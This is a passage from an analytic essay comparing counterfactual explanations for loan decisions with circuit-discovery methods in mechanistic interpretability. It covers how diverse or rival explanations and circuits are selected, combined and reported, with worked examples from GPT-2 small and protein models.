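Clara Bove and colleagues had a more favourable result in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (2023), a laboratory study with a loan scenario. Their 112 participants understood the decision better and were more satisfied with several counterfactuals than with one. The two studies are compatible if a few explanations are better than either one or many. Neither measured whether a person with several options is more likely to find one they can use, which is the benefit Laugel and colleagues have in mind.

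### Explanations that the person asks for

People who want to challenge a decision need something different. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to overturn a past one. They call a decision contestable if the person affected has information they can use as a basis for demanding its reversal.

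Recourse and contesting a decision call for different counterfactuals. Advice about the future has to concern things a person can change, such as work experience. Complaints usually concern things the decision should not have depended on, such as race or age, which people mostly can't change. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The first change may be smaller by the employer's measure. Huang and Grote argue that he should still be able to rely on the second, because no measure of smallness is authoritative enough to rule it out.

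One more counterfactual may not be enough. A model could reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Only changing both race and gender reveals the discrimination. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of protected features. With one alternative value for each of five features, there are 31.

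Huang and Grote therefore propose letting the applicant put a limited number of invented cases to the model and see what it decides. DiCE instead searches for changes that reverse the decision, and diversifies them with a formula that doesn't depend on which features are suspect. An applicant who asks "what if I were white?" learns something even if the answer is still a rejection. Under this proposal, the company also couldn't choose which explanation to show, although someone would still have to check that the company ran the real model.

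Huang and Grote admit several limits. The number of questions has to be capped, because unlimited questions would let people reconstruct the model or infer private data, but a cap makes it easier to miss the question that matters. Many people also wouldn't know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the field and the law could help choose the questions, but hiring them costs money. Some errors also need no counterfactual. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt for a mortgage applicant, the simplest remedy is to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

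### Searching for a circuit that avoids the last one

The circuit version of this idea is in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. The researchers look for subgraphs of GPT-2 small that perform a task while every edge outside them carries zero, which they call sheaves. Their search gives each edge *e* an adjustable number ℓₑ. A function σ turns this into a value between 0 and 1 that acts as the strength of the case for keeping the edge. The program then adjusts all the numbers at once to minimise

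$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\sigma(\ell_e),\qquad L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(\ell_e)$$

The fidelity term penalises wrong answers from the subgraph. The sparsity term penalises every edge in *E*, so the program keeps an edge only if it helps. The completeness term penalises the subgraph if the rest of the network can still do the task without it. The overlap term adds a second penalty for every edge in *R*, the edges that earlier searches chose. At full strength, a new edge therefore has a penalty of λₛ/|*E*|, and a previously chosen edge has a penalty of (λₛ + λₒ)/|*E*|. The program can still reuse an edge, but only if the benefit outweighs the extra penalty.

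Fidelity corresponds to validity in DiCE, sparsity corresponds to closeness, and the overlap penalty corresponds to the determinant. The main difference is that DiCE chooses its whole set at once, while this method searches repeatedly, and each search avoids the results of the earlier ones.

For the IOI task, the two least similar subgraphs the researchers found have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, an edge overlap of 4.1 percent. Both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. In a series of 20 successive searches that penalized overlap, the first two subgraphs shared 213 edges, an overlap of 12.9 percent. When only the random seed changed, a pair overlapped by 18.5 percent. Pairs for several grammar tasks and for the Python task overlapped by 5 to 11 percent, with each subgraph at least 91 percent accurate. Across 20 IOI searches, the penalty lowered average accuracy only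 from 99.95 to 99.6 percent, and the subgraphs found with it were slightly smaller.

### How much the subgraphs share

The researchers describe an overlap of 4.1 percent as close to chance, which can be checked from the sizes of the two subgraphs. One has 1,158 edges, or 3.56 percent of the total, so the network has about 32,500 edges. Two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges would then share about 46 (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500). The same kind of calculation works for the series of 20 subgraphs, which had 928 edges on average.

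| Number of edges | Found by the search | Expected from random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the pair | 96 | 46 |
| In all 20 subgraphs | 11 | 0 |
| In at least one of the 20 | 7,382 | about 14,300 |

So the pair shares twice as many edges as chance predicts, even though the search penalized sharing. Together, the 20 subgraphs use about half as many different edges as random sets would. Some of this overlap is expected, because a working subgraph has to connect the input to the output and a random set of edges usually doesn't. But 11 edges appear in all 20 subgraphs, and with every other edge set to zero, the model still chooses the right name more than 90 percent of the time.

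From those 11 the researchers extracted a three-edge subgraph with 86.7 percent accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values that attention head 10.7 copies, and from that head to the output. When they deleted these three edges from the IOI subgraphs they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 percent, about the same as guessing between two names. When they banned the three edges from the start, the search found no subgraph more than 80 percent accurate.

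They nevertheless conclude that none of the three edges is indispensable. Deleting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, though deleting any two reduced it to about 31 percent. They also split the IOI prompts by whether the recipient's name comes first or second. For each half alone, the search found accurate subgraphs that avoided all three edges, but each half is a narrower task than the whole. For the full task, the evidence suggests that the subgraphs share a small core and differ in roughly a thousand other edges that contribute much less.

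Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, so in the intact model it lowers the score of the right name. In the three-edge subgraph, the inputs that determine where the head attends are zero, so it presumably attends to all the earlier words equally. It would then lower each name's score once for every time the name appears, so the score of "John", which appears twice, would fall more. If this explanation is right, the subgraph succeeds by counting names, which is not how the model ordinarily uses that head.

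### The pigeonhole argument

The researchers also offer a mathematical reason to expect many different subgraphs. Suppose that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's outputs, so a subgraph's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. Let there be *D* outputs in total (the number of prompts times the number of scores recorded for each), and let no edge change any output by more than *B*. A subgraph with *s* edges then changes each output by at most *sB* in either direction. Divide this range of possible effects into cells of width δ. The number of cells is at most

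$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

If there are more subgraphs than cells, at least two subgraphs must share a cell, so their effects on every output differ by at most δ. If the average number of subgraphs per cell is greater than the number that could closely resemble any one subgraph, some cell contains two subgraphs with low overlap. Small differences in output don't change the answer if the model prefers the right name by a large enough margin.

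The proof guarantees a collision only if the number of outputs, *D*, is small enough. It uses a simplified graph with one removable edge for each head and MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges, and there are about 6 × 10⁴⁵ ways to choose 78 of them. If *B* equals δ, there are at most 157ᴰ cells, so a collision is certain only up to *D* = 20, for example one logit difference on each of 20 prompts. By the same arithmetic, the 32,500 edges of the detailed graph would raise this limit to about 2,170. That is still too few for the scores of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary on even one prompt.

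A larger gap in the argument is that two subgraphs in the same cell resemble each other but needn't resemble the full model, so both could give the same wrong answers. The theorem assumes that they are close to the full model rather than deriving this from the counting. It therefore explains why a model with one faithful subgraph might well have others, but doesn't prove that the model has them.

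### Whether the model uses what the search finds

A subgraph that performs a task may be something the model relies on, or something the search assembled from parts that ordinarily do other work. The method could easily produce the second kind, because it sets about 96 percent of the edges to zero, which never happens in normal use, and then adjusts which edges it keeps until the subgraph gives the right answers.

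The researchers also argue that their subgraphs differ from the backup heads in the IOI task because the subgraphs are already active in normal operation. In support, they report that the network is right only about 46 percent of the time without a given subgraph, so each one contains something the model needs.

This result is weaker support than it seems, because the completeness term rewards the search for producing it. It is also hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. When P is removed from the max(P, Q) network, Q still produces the correct output, but GPT-2 small fails without the first subgraph, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges remain. The most likely reason is that the 96 missing edges include parts that both subgraphs need. Deleting two of the three core edges is enough to ruin the full model's performance.

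Their better evidence that different circuits are not just a product of zeroing comes from methods that use other values. Edge Pruning, another search that adjusts all the edges at once, replaced the unused ones with values from corrupted prompts. Its IOI circuits were 98.7 percent accurate on average, and the two least alike overlapped by only 6.4 percent, even though the search had no penalty for overlap.

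But the circuits had much more in common when the goal was more demanding and the replacement values were more ordinary. When the researchers required Edge Pruning's circuits to match the model's whole output instead of just favoring the right name, the lowest overlap rose to 34 percent. They also varied the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer. When the replacement values came from other prompts, 174 edges appeared in every circuit, about half of an average circuit. When the values were zeros, 302 edges appeared in every circuit, but that was only a seventh of an average one.

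One experiment would come close to settling whether the model uses both subgraphs. The researcher would run the full model with nothing set to zero and corrupt only the 1,062 edges unique to the first subgraph, then only the 1,193 unique to the second, then both groups together. Corrupting random groups of edges of the same size, spread over the same layers, would give a baseline for the damage. If each group did more damage than its random counterpart, the model would be using both. If neither did so alone but the two together did, they would be redundant, like P and Q. If even the two together did no more damage than random edges, most of each subgraph would be an artifact of the search.

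An easier check is to search for a subgraph that gives the wrong answer. GPT-2 small gives the right name on all the prompts in this test, so it has no mechanism that makes it prefer the giver, "John". If the search found a subgraph that named the giver every time, then finding one that named the recipient every time would be weak evidence about how the model works.

### Options for a person, counterexamples for a researcher

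A loan applicant who is refused and receives three valid counterfactuals needs only one that she can act on. The other two are also true, and she loses only the time it takes to read them. Diverse counterfactuals are useful to her if they involve different actions, and a handful is enough.

Researchers don't have to choose one circuit to act on, so they benefit from diverse circuits in a different way. A second circuit that passes the same test under the same contrast is enough to refute the claim that the first is *the* circuit for the task, and later ones add little to that refutation. A long series may be most useful for showing which edges the search can't remove. The IOI search strongly favored dropping the three core edges but found no circuit that did the whole task without them. This is better evidence that the edges matter than their presence in any single circuit.

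## Aggregating, selecting and standardising

A refused applicant can read a few explanations, and a researcher can learn from a rival circuit, but both usually want one answer. They can select the best candidate, combine the candidates, or agree on a standard question before searching. Researchers have tried all three approaches for both counterfactual explanations and circuits. How well they work depends mostly on whether the candidates answer the same question.

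### Selecting a counterfactual by several criteria

Counterfactual search methods aim for different qualities, such as small changes, few changes or plausibility, and these often conflict. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, concludes that no single method is best and describes an alternative, developed with two colleagues, that runs several good methods and then narrows down their results.

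The program first drops every dominated explanation, meaning one for which another explanation is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rest form the Pareto front. If the front is short, the person can look through it. If it is long, the program constructs an ideal point from the best value on each criterion and returns the real explanation closest to it.

In the loan example, the three explanations score as follows on three criteria:

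| Change | Total change | Total change, each amount divided by its typical spread | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 60 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Savings from 5 to 15 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt from 10 to 0, savings from 5 to 10 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The savings explanation dominates the one that combines debt and savings, so the front contains income and savings. The ideal point is (10, 1, 1). Income is 10 away from it on the first criterion and savings is 1 away on the second, but the two criteria use different units. If each criterion is rescaled from 0 for the best explanation to 1 for the worst, both explanations are exactly 1 away from the ideal point, so the method doesn't favour either. It eliminates the combined explanation but doesn't resolve the original disagreement between distance measures.

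Stefanowski reports that the selected counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single methods on several data sets, but also argues that the field seldom tests its explanations on people. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues ran such a test in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025). They trained a decision tree on invented loan applications with five features, then showed 20 online workers 20 refusals, each with two counterfactuals. One counterfactual in each pair was closer by the standard measure, which divides each change by the feature's range and adds up the results. The other was closer by a measure that counted some changes as harder than others, using weights the researchers had set themselves.

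The workers chose the counterfactual that was closer by the standard measure 63.81 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. This is weak evidence of how the measure would do in general, because the two measures disagreed on every pair. The researchers' own weights matched only about 36 percent of choices, and the workers' comments may explain why. One would rather have moved from a private to a government job than asked for a smaller loan, and others ranked the features in different orders.

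After a longer study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues proposed a model with two stages. It first discards any counterfactual that changes a feature by more than the person will accept. Among the rest, it picks the one with the lowest weighted distance,

$$\text{WeightedProx}(x, x') = \sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{Range}_i}$$

where the weights *w* come from the person's own choices between pairs of counterfactuals. This model predicted people's preferences with 84.37 percent accuracy. The two percentages come from different experiments, but a model fitted to each person should do better than one measure for everybody. The drawback is that a lender would have to question each applicant before it could use the model.

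Suppose the refused applicant finds raising her income twice as hard as saving, and a relative has offered to forgive most of her debt. Her weights might be 2 for income, 1 for savings and 0.25 for debt. With each change again divided by its typical spread, the income and savings explanations both have a weighted distance of 2, while paying off the debt and saving a little has a distance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. This last explanation is the best for her, but it was excluded from the Pareto front. Filtering by general criteria can therefore remove the option a particular person needs, so her own weights and limits should be applied first.

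### Selecting the smallest circuit

Researchers with several circuits tend to prefer the smallest. This is sensible within one contrast, although it can't separate {P} from {Q} in the max(P, Q) network. Across contrasts, it favours the contrast that removes the least information. In the toy IOI network, choosing the smallest circuit means choosing {W}, the circuit for the swapped prompt, over {D, W} for three different names and {F, D, W} for zeros. But {W} keeps none of the margin when everything else is set to zero.

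Pomerants and colleagues used circuit size when they chose close substitutes as their main way of corrupting a protein. That was reasonable because the small circuits had also worked with the other replacements. In the toy network, {W} would fail the same test. A safer rule is to take the smallest circuit that passes under every contrast the researcher's claim covers, which is {F, D, W} if the claim covers all three of the toy network's contrasts.

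### Combining equally accurate models

A lender with several equally accurate models can let them vote on each loan, but the vote doesn't settle which explanation to give. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five models. Models 1, 2 and 3 refuse an applicant, models 4 and 5 approve her, and each model has a counterfactual that would reverse its own decision. Model 2 would still refuse her after the change from model 1 or model 3, and model 1 would still refuse her after the change from model 2. The lender could give her the counterfactuals from all three refusing models, but whichever she follows, at least one of those models will still refuse her. If the lender gives her only counterfactuals that work on all three, she gets none.

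Jiang and colleagues propose argumentative ensembling, which treats the models and their counterfactuals as arguments in a debate. A model and its counterfactual support each other. Two models conflict if they decide differently, and a model conflicts with another model's counterfactual if that counterfactual does not change the first model's decision. The lender can rank the models, for instance by accuracy, and then a lower-ranked model cannot attack a higher-ranked one. The method returns the largest set of models and counterfactuals that has no internal conflict and can counter every attack on its members.

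In the example, models 1 and 3 form a compatible pair, as do models 4 and 5. Without a ranking, the pairs tie. Jiang and colleagues rank the models by accuracy. Model 5 scores 0.87, model 3 scores 0.86 and model 1 scores 0.85, so model 5 attacks models 1 and 3, and neither can attack it in return. The method keeps models 4 and 5 and approves the loan, although three of the five models would refuse it.

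To see how often such problems arise, Jiang and colleagues trained 150 neural networks on each of three data sets, two about credit and one about reoffending, and drew groups of 10, 20 or 30 from them. When they kept every counterfactual from the majority, each worked on only 53 to 76 percent of the majority's models on average. Keeping only those that worked on the whole majority left 34 to 70 percent of people with no explanation. Argumentative ensembling always returned counterfactuals that worked on every model it kept, but it kept only 23 to 58 percent of the models. Its decisions matched the majority vote for 83 to 99 percent of people, depending on the data and the ranking. Accuracy was mostly similar, though on one credit data set with 30 unranked models it fell from 71.0 to 68.3 percent.

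The lender can do this because it chooses which models make its decisions. Once it adopts models 4 and 5, their counterfactuals are true statements about how it decides. A researcher explaining a trained network has no such choice, because leaving out whatever conflicts with a tidy explanation would not change what the network does.

### Combining circuits from different contrasts

Circuits are sets of parts, so a researcher can take their union, the parts that most of them contain, or their intersection. For the three toy IOI circuits, these are {F, D, W}, {D, W} and {W}.

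These circuits are nested, so their union is the circuit found with zeros and their intersection is the one found with the swapped prompt. Parekh (2026) likewise observes in *CIRCUS* that when circuits pruned to different sizes are nested, their consensus is the smallest one.

The union contains every part that matters under at least one contrast, and the intersection contains the parts that matter under all of them. The majority circuit is harder to interpret because it depends on how many contrasts of each kind the researcher includes, even when the network stays the same. If the researcher adds two more contrasts that swap the roles with other wording, W has five votes out of five, D has two and F has one, so the majority circuit shrinks from {D, W} to {W}.

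The result also depends on how the network encodes a fact. When the reversed repetition detector N replaces D, the circuits are {W}, {N, W} and {F, W}. The majority circuit is now {W}, although the network gives the same output as before on every prompt.

Another option is to average the effect of replacing each component, which is how far the margin moves from 2.

| Component | Effect, swapped prompt | Effect, three different names | Effect, zeros | Average |
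|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

A cut-off of 1 leaves {W}, a cut-off of 0.5 leaves {D, W} and a cut-off of 0.25 leaves all three components. The average can therefore reproduce any of the original circuits, depending on a cut-off that does not reflect the researcher's question. The average also gives the most weight to the swapped prompt for W, because that prompt reverses the margin and the others only remove it.

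Averaging over contrasts makes sense when the contrasts are a fair sample of something. For example, someone who wants to know which parts of a model matter most as real users vary their prompts could sample those variations and average over them. Noise, zeros, swapped names and unrelated names are not a sample of anything that happens to a model in use. Each is used to answer a different question, and an average over them doesn't answer any of those questions.

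### Voting over repeated runs

Repeated runs under one contrast are different, because they all address the same question. Suppose a needed edge enters the circuit in 80 percent of runs and an unneeded edge in 20 percent. If we keep edges found in at least three of five runs, we keep the needed edge 94 percent of the time and the unneeded one 6 percent. If we require at least four of five, the figures are 74 percent and 0.7 percent. More runs would separate the two edges further.

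Pomerants and colleagues applied the four-of-five rule to their protein circuits, drawing new sequences for each run.

| Model and parts | Found in at least one run | Kept by the vote | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3, attention heads | 180 | 149 | 83% |
| ESM-3, neurons | 9,461 | 3,394 | 36% |
| ESM-C, attention heads | 124 | 102 | 82% |
| ESM-C, neurons | 19,233 | 3,510 | 18% |

(ESM-C is a related protein model.) The neuron figures understate how consistent the runs were, because the first column counts every neuron that any run selected. A typical run on ESM-3 kept about 2.8 percent of the neurons in each layer and the vote kept 1.7 percent of all neurons, so about three-fifths of a run's neurons were consistent. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that the rest partly reflect a fixed quota per layer and neurons that matter only for particular proteins. If so, the vote removed some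 neurons that do matter for those proteins.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned voting into a guarantee. Their program deletes each example from the data set with probability *p*, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this many times. A component is in the circuit if the share of runs that include it exceeds a threshold τ, and out if the share that exclude it does. Otherwise the program abstains, and leaves the component out. With a chosen level of confidence, every decision to include or exclude a component stays the same if someone adds, removes or substitutes up to *r* examples, where

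$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With τ = 0.95, *r* is 5 when *p* = 0.9 but 0 when *p* = 0.5, so a useful guarantee requires deleting most of the data in each run.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. For the language tasks, their circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges than those found by EAP-IG, the search method whose results they voted over, with the same or better accuracy. The circuit for "African crocodile" in an image classifier kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped ones that respond to birds. This is good evidence that much of the variation in circuits between runs is noise. The guarantee does not cover a new corruption scheme, which would change every pair of prompts in the data set rather than five.

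More data has a similar effect to more votes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of vision transformers, found that circuits for the same image class became steadily more stable across runs as the number of sample images increased. It also traced some of the variation to small differences in which of several similar components each run selected. Adding images may not remove this variation.

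The max(P, Q) network shows why. If a search keeps P in half of its runs and Q in the other half, a four-of-five vote usually keeps neither, and the resulting circuit has a faithfulness of 0. A bare majority keeps whichever happened to be kept in more runs. A search that always tries to delete P first is no better, because it returns {Q} every time, so the vote is unanimous and P never appears. Averaging scores also fails, because replacing P or Q alone in the original run has no effect and both average 0.

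Recording which parts appear together would help. P and Q each appear in half of the runs, so if they were unrelated, they would appear together in a quarter of them. They never do, which suggests that they are substitutes. A researcher who sees this can test the two together and report that either is enough.

Parekh votes across pruning cut-offs rather than across runs. The method takes one graph of influences between features for a single prompt, prunes it with several combinations of node and edge cut-offs, and counts how often each edge survives. Parekh calls edges that always survive the core, those that survive in at least half of the versions contingent, and the rest noise. In one analysis with three versions, the core was 625 edges, about 2.5 percent of the union of the versions, while contingent edges carried 45 percent of the total influence. In a test on 20 prompts, patching the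 core's nodes moved the answer 57 percent as far as patching all the nodes in the union. The core is a compact summary, but calling the least frequent edges noise is risky, since a rarely chosen edge may be one of several substitutes.

### Averaging methods in a shared task

Researchers have also combined several search methods, most visibly in a 2025 competition that used the MIB benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the scoring, which Mueller and colleagues had designed. Each method ranks the edges of a model, and the organisers build circuits of many sizes from the ranking. If *f* is the faithfulness of the circuit *C*ₖ that keeps a share *k* of the edges, the two scores are

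$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly circuits favour the right answer, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits are from the model in either direction, and 0 is best. Circuits with a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5.

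Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined EAP-IG with two related gradient-based methods. For each edge, they tried taking the highest of the three scores (similar to a union), the lowest (similar to an intersection) and the average. The average worked best. They also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, then averaged the result with the other three methods' scores. The table gives their results on the hidden test set, averaged over three combinations of model and task.

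| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Average of the three gradient methods | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| EAP-IG followed by Edge Pruning | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Averaging the three gradient methods did not improve results overall. It helped on the IOI task but hurt on multiple-choice questions, where CPR fell from 1.15 to 0.79. Averaging cancels only errors that differ between methods, and these three make similar approximations. The gain came from adding Edge Pruning, which works differently, but CMD did not improve, so the combined circuits favoured the right answer more strongly without matching the model more closely. With a CPR of 1.83, they far overshoot the model, probably because they leave out parts that work against the right answer.

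These results are consistent with the argument for voting within one contrast, but they don't test the argument against averaging across contrasts, because every method in the competition used the same corrupted prompt for each original. The ensembles therefore combined several estimates of one quantity.

Another entry came closer to voting over runs. Arad and colleagues report that Nikankin and colleagues resampled the prompts and removed edges whose scores changed sign between samples. The entry's CMD was within 0.01 of EAP-IG's in eight of nine comparisons and much worse in the other (0.45 against 0.14). It also selected edges differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of the filter.

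MIB's own baselines are evidence that different contrasts give different rankings. Mueller and colleagues ranked edges with the same method, EAP, using three kinds of replacement, and then scored all the circuits with corrupted prompts. For the IOI task on GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.03 for rankings from corrupted prompts, 0.29 for those from averages and 0.30 for those from constants chosen to do the least harm. They note that the first ranking had an advantage because it was tested under the same conditions used to find it. They also trained a small model to contain a known IOI circuit and scored each ranking by how well it separated the true edges from the others. On this test, where 0.5 is chance, the ranking from corrupted prompts did slightly worse, scoring 0.73 against 0.78 for averages and 0.77 for the constants. So the large gap on GPT-2 small mostly shows that the rankings fit different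 tests. An average of them would probably fit each test less well than the ranking made for it.

### Fixing the contrast in advance

MIB avoids the problem by requiring everyone to use the same counterfactual for each prompt. In its multiple-choice tasks, for example, the counterfactual changes the answer letters or their order. Mueller and colleagues prefer such prompts to noise and constants because they give each component only values that it takes on some real input. A private test set with new names and objects discourages researchers from tuning a method to the public prompts.

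If two methods return different circuits under the same fixed counterfactuals, the difference can't come from the contrast, so researchers can look for errors or redundancy instead. But the competition could just as well have used averages as its standard, and other circuits might then have won.

For counterfactual explanations, the equivalent would be a law that prescribes a distance measure and a search method. Lenders could no longer pick the ranking that suits them, and an auditor could check every explanation by rerunning the search. This would disadvantage applicants, because a standard measure ignores differences in what each of them finds difficult. The weights that Choudhury and colleagues fixed for everybody matched only 36 percent of choices. A workable compromise might be for the law to fix everything except the weights and limits, which the applicant would set.

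A standard also has to fix the right analysis choice. Mahale proposes a test for regulators, who under the EU's AI Act may receive circuits as evidence of how a high-risk system works. Evidence passes if at least a share 1 − α of reasonable analyses produce the same statement, where α is the share of dissent the regulator tolerates. For the IOI circuit, the most common statement came from 41 percent of analyses, while even the loosest tolerance required 80 percent. In Mahale's analysis, the combination of replacement method and corrupted prompts explained 79 percent of the variation in circuit size, while the choice of faithfulness metric explained less than 1 percent. Yet fixing the metric reduced disagreement between the statements most, from 73 to 59 percent of pairs, so a regulator who looked only at circuit size would fix the wrong choice.

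Mahale's test is itself a vote across different contrasts, so a low share doesn't prove that the evidence is unreliable. {W} and {D, W} would count as disagreeing although both are correct. A regulator should first fix the question and then require analyses of that question to agree. Those analyses might well still disagree. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and recorded only whether they lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, 27 percent of pairs disagreed, although these circuits also came from different contrasts.

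### Learning the replacement value

Optimal ablation, the method of Li and Janson, is a different kind of standard. It needs no corrupted prompts, which are hard to design for many tasks. The least harmful constant for each component is the one that minimises the average loss over a set of prompts:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here *M* is the full model, *Mₐ* is the model with the component's output set to the constant *a*, and 𝓛 is the loss, which measures how different their outputs are. Li and Janson argue that this is the natural choice among all replacements that carry no information about the prompt. If the replacement is drawn at random, its average loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those losses.

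They also compared how different replacements rank the components of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched corrupted prompts, compared with 0.83 for averages and 0.59 for zeros. Among circuits of 1,000 edges, the best one found under optimal ablation was 32 percent closer to the full model than the best found under corrupted prompts, and 62 percent closer than the best found under averages.

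If the loss is the squared difference in margins, the learned constants in the toy IOI network equal the averages over ordinary IOI prompts, so the circuit is again {W}. Adding sentences with three different names to the set of prompts doesn't put D back in the circuit, because W is 0 on those sentences and the margin is therefore 0 whatever D outputs. Li and Janson would say that replacing D with 0 on an ordinary IOI prompt halves the margin only by spoofing, because D then signals that no name is repeated while W signals that John appears twice.

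That is a fair account of D's effect, and a strong argument for {W} as the answer to "which information does the network need?". But optimal ablation hides the fact that switching D off halves the margin, which matters to someone who plans to do so. Like averages, the constants also preserve whatever the prompts have in common, so the contrast depends on which prompts are chosen.

This standard does not remove redundancy either. If P and Q are equal on every prompt in the set, replacing either one with a constant 0 leaves max(P, Q) unchanged, so {P} and {Q} both remain perfectly faithful.

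### What a report of a circuit should state

No rule for reducing many circuits to one works in every case, so a report should let readers see which question the circuit answers and how many other circuits might also answer it. The list below draws on the choices that Mahale and Miller and colleagues varied, and on the failures described above.

- The contrast: the original prompts, the corrupted prompts or other replacement values, and the foil. "Three different names" is not enough unless the report says whether all the names changed or only one.
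- The test: whether it replaces edges or whole components, at which token positions, in which direction, and with what metric, cut-off and method of averaging over prompts.
- Reference scores for the full model, the fully replaced network and random circuits of the same size.
- The number of repeated searches, what changed between them, how often each part appeared, and which parts never appeared together.
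- The circuit's score under other contrasts, listed separately and not averaged.
- Any search for a rival circuit under the same contrast, and its result.
- Every analysis that the researcher tried, including those that found no circuit.

Reporting the analyses that found no circuit matters because their share can depend heavily on the metric. In Mahale's study, 0.3 percent of analyses found no circuit with the required score when the metric measured the damage from removing the circuit, but 78 percent found none when it measured how well the circuit does alone. A paper that reported only the successes would mostly reflect the lenient metric. The researcher should also choose the contrast and the rule for selecting a circuit before seeing the results, for the same reason that a lender should declare its ranking in advance.

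For simple cases such a report can be short. For the toy IOI network it might read, "When we replace every other component with its value from the swapped prompt, W alone keeps the full margin of 2. With values from three different names it keeps 1, and with zeros it keeps none." For the max(P, Q) network, one sentence is enough: "Either P or Q alone keeps the output at 1, and replacing both brings it to 0."
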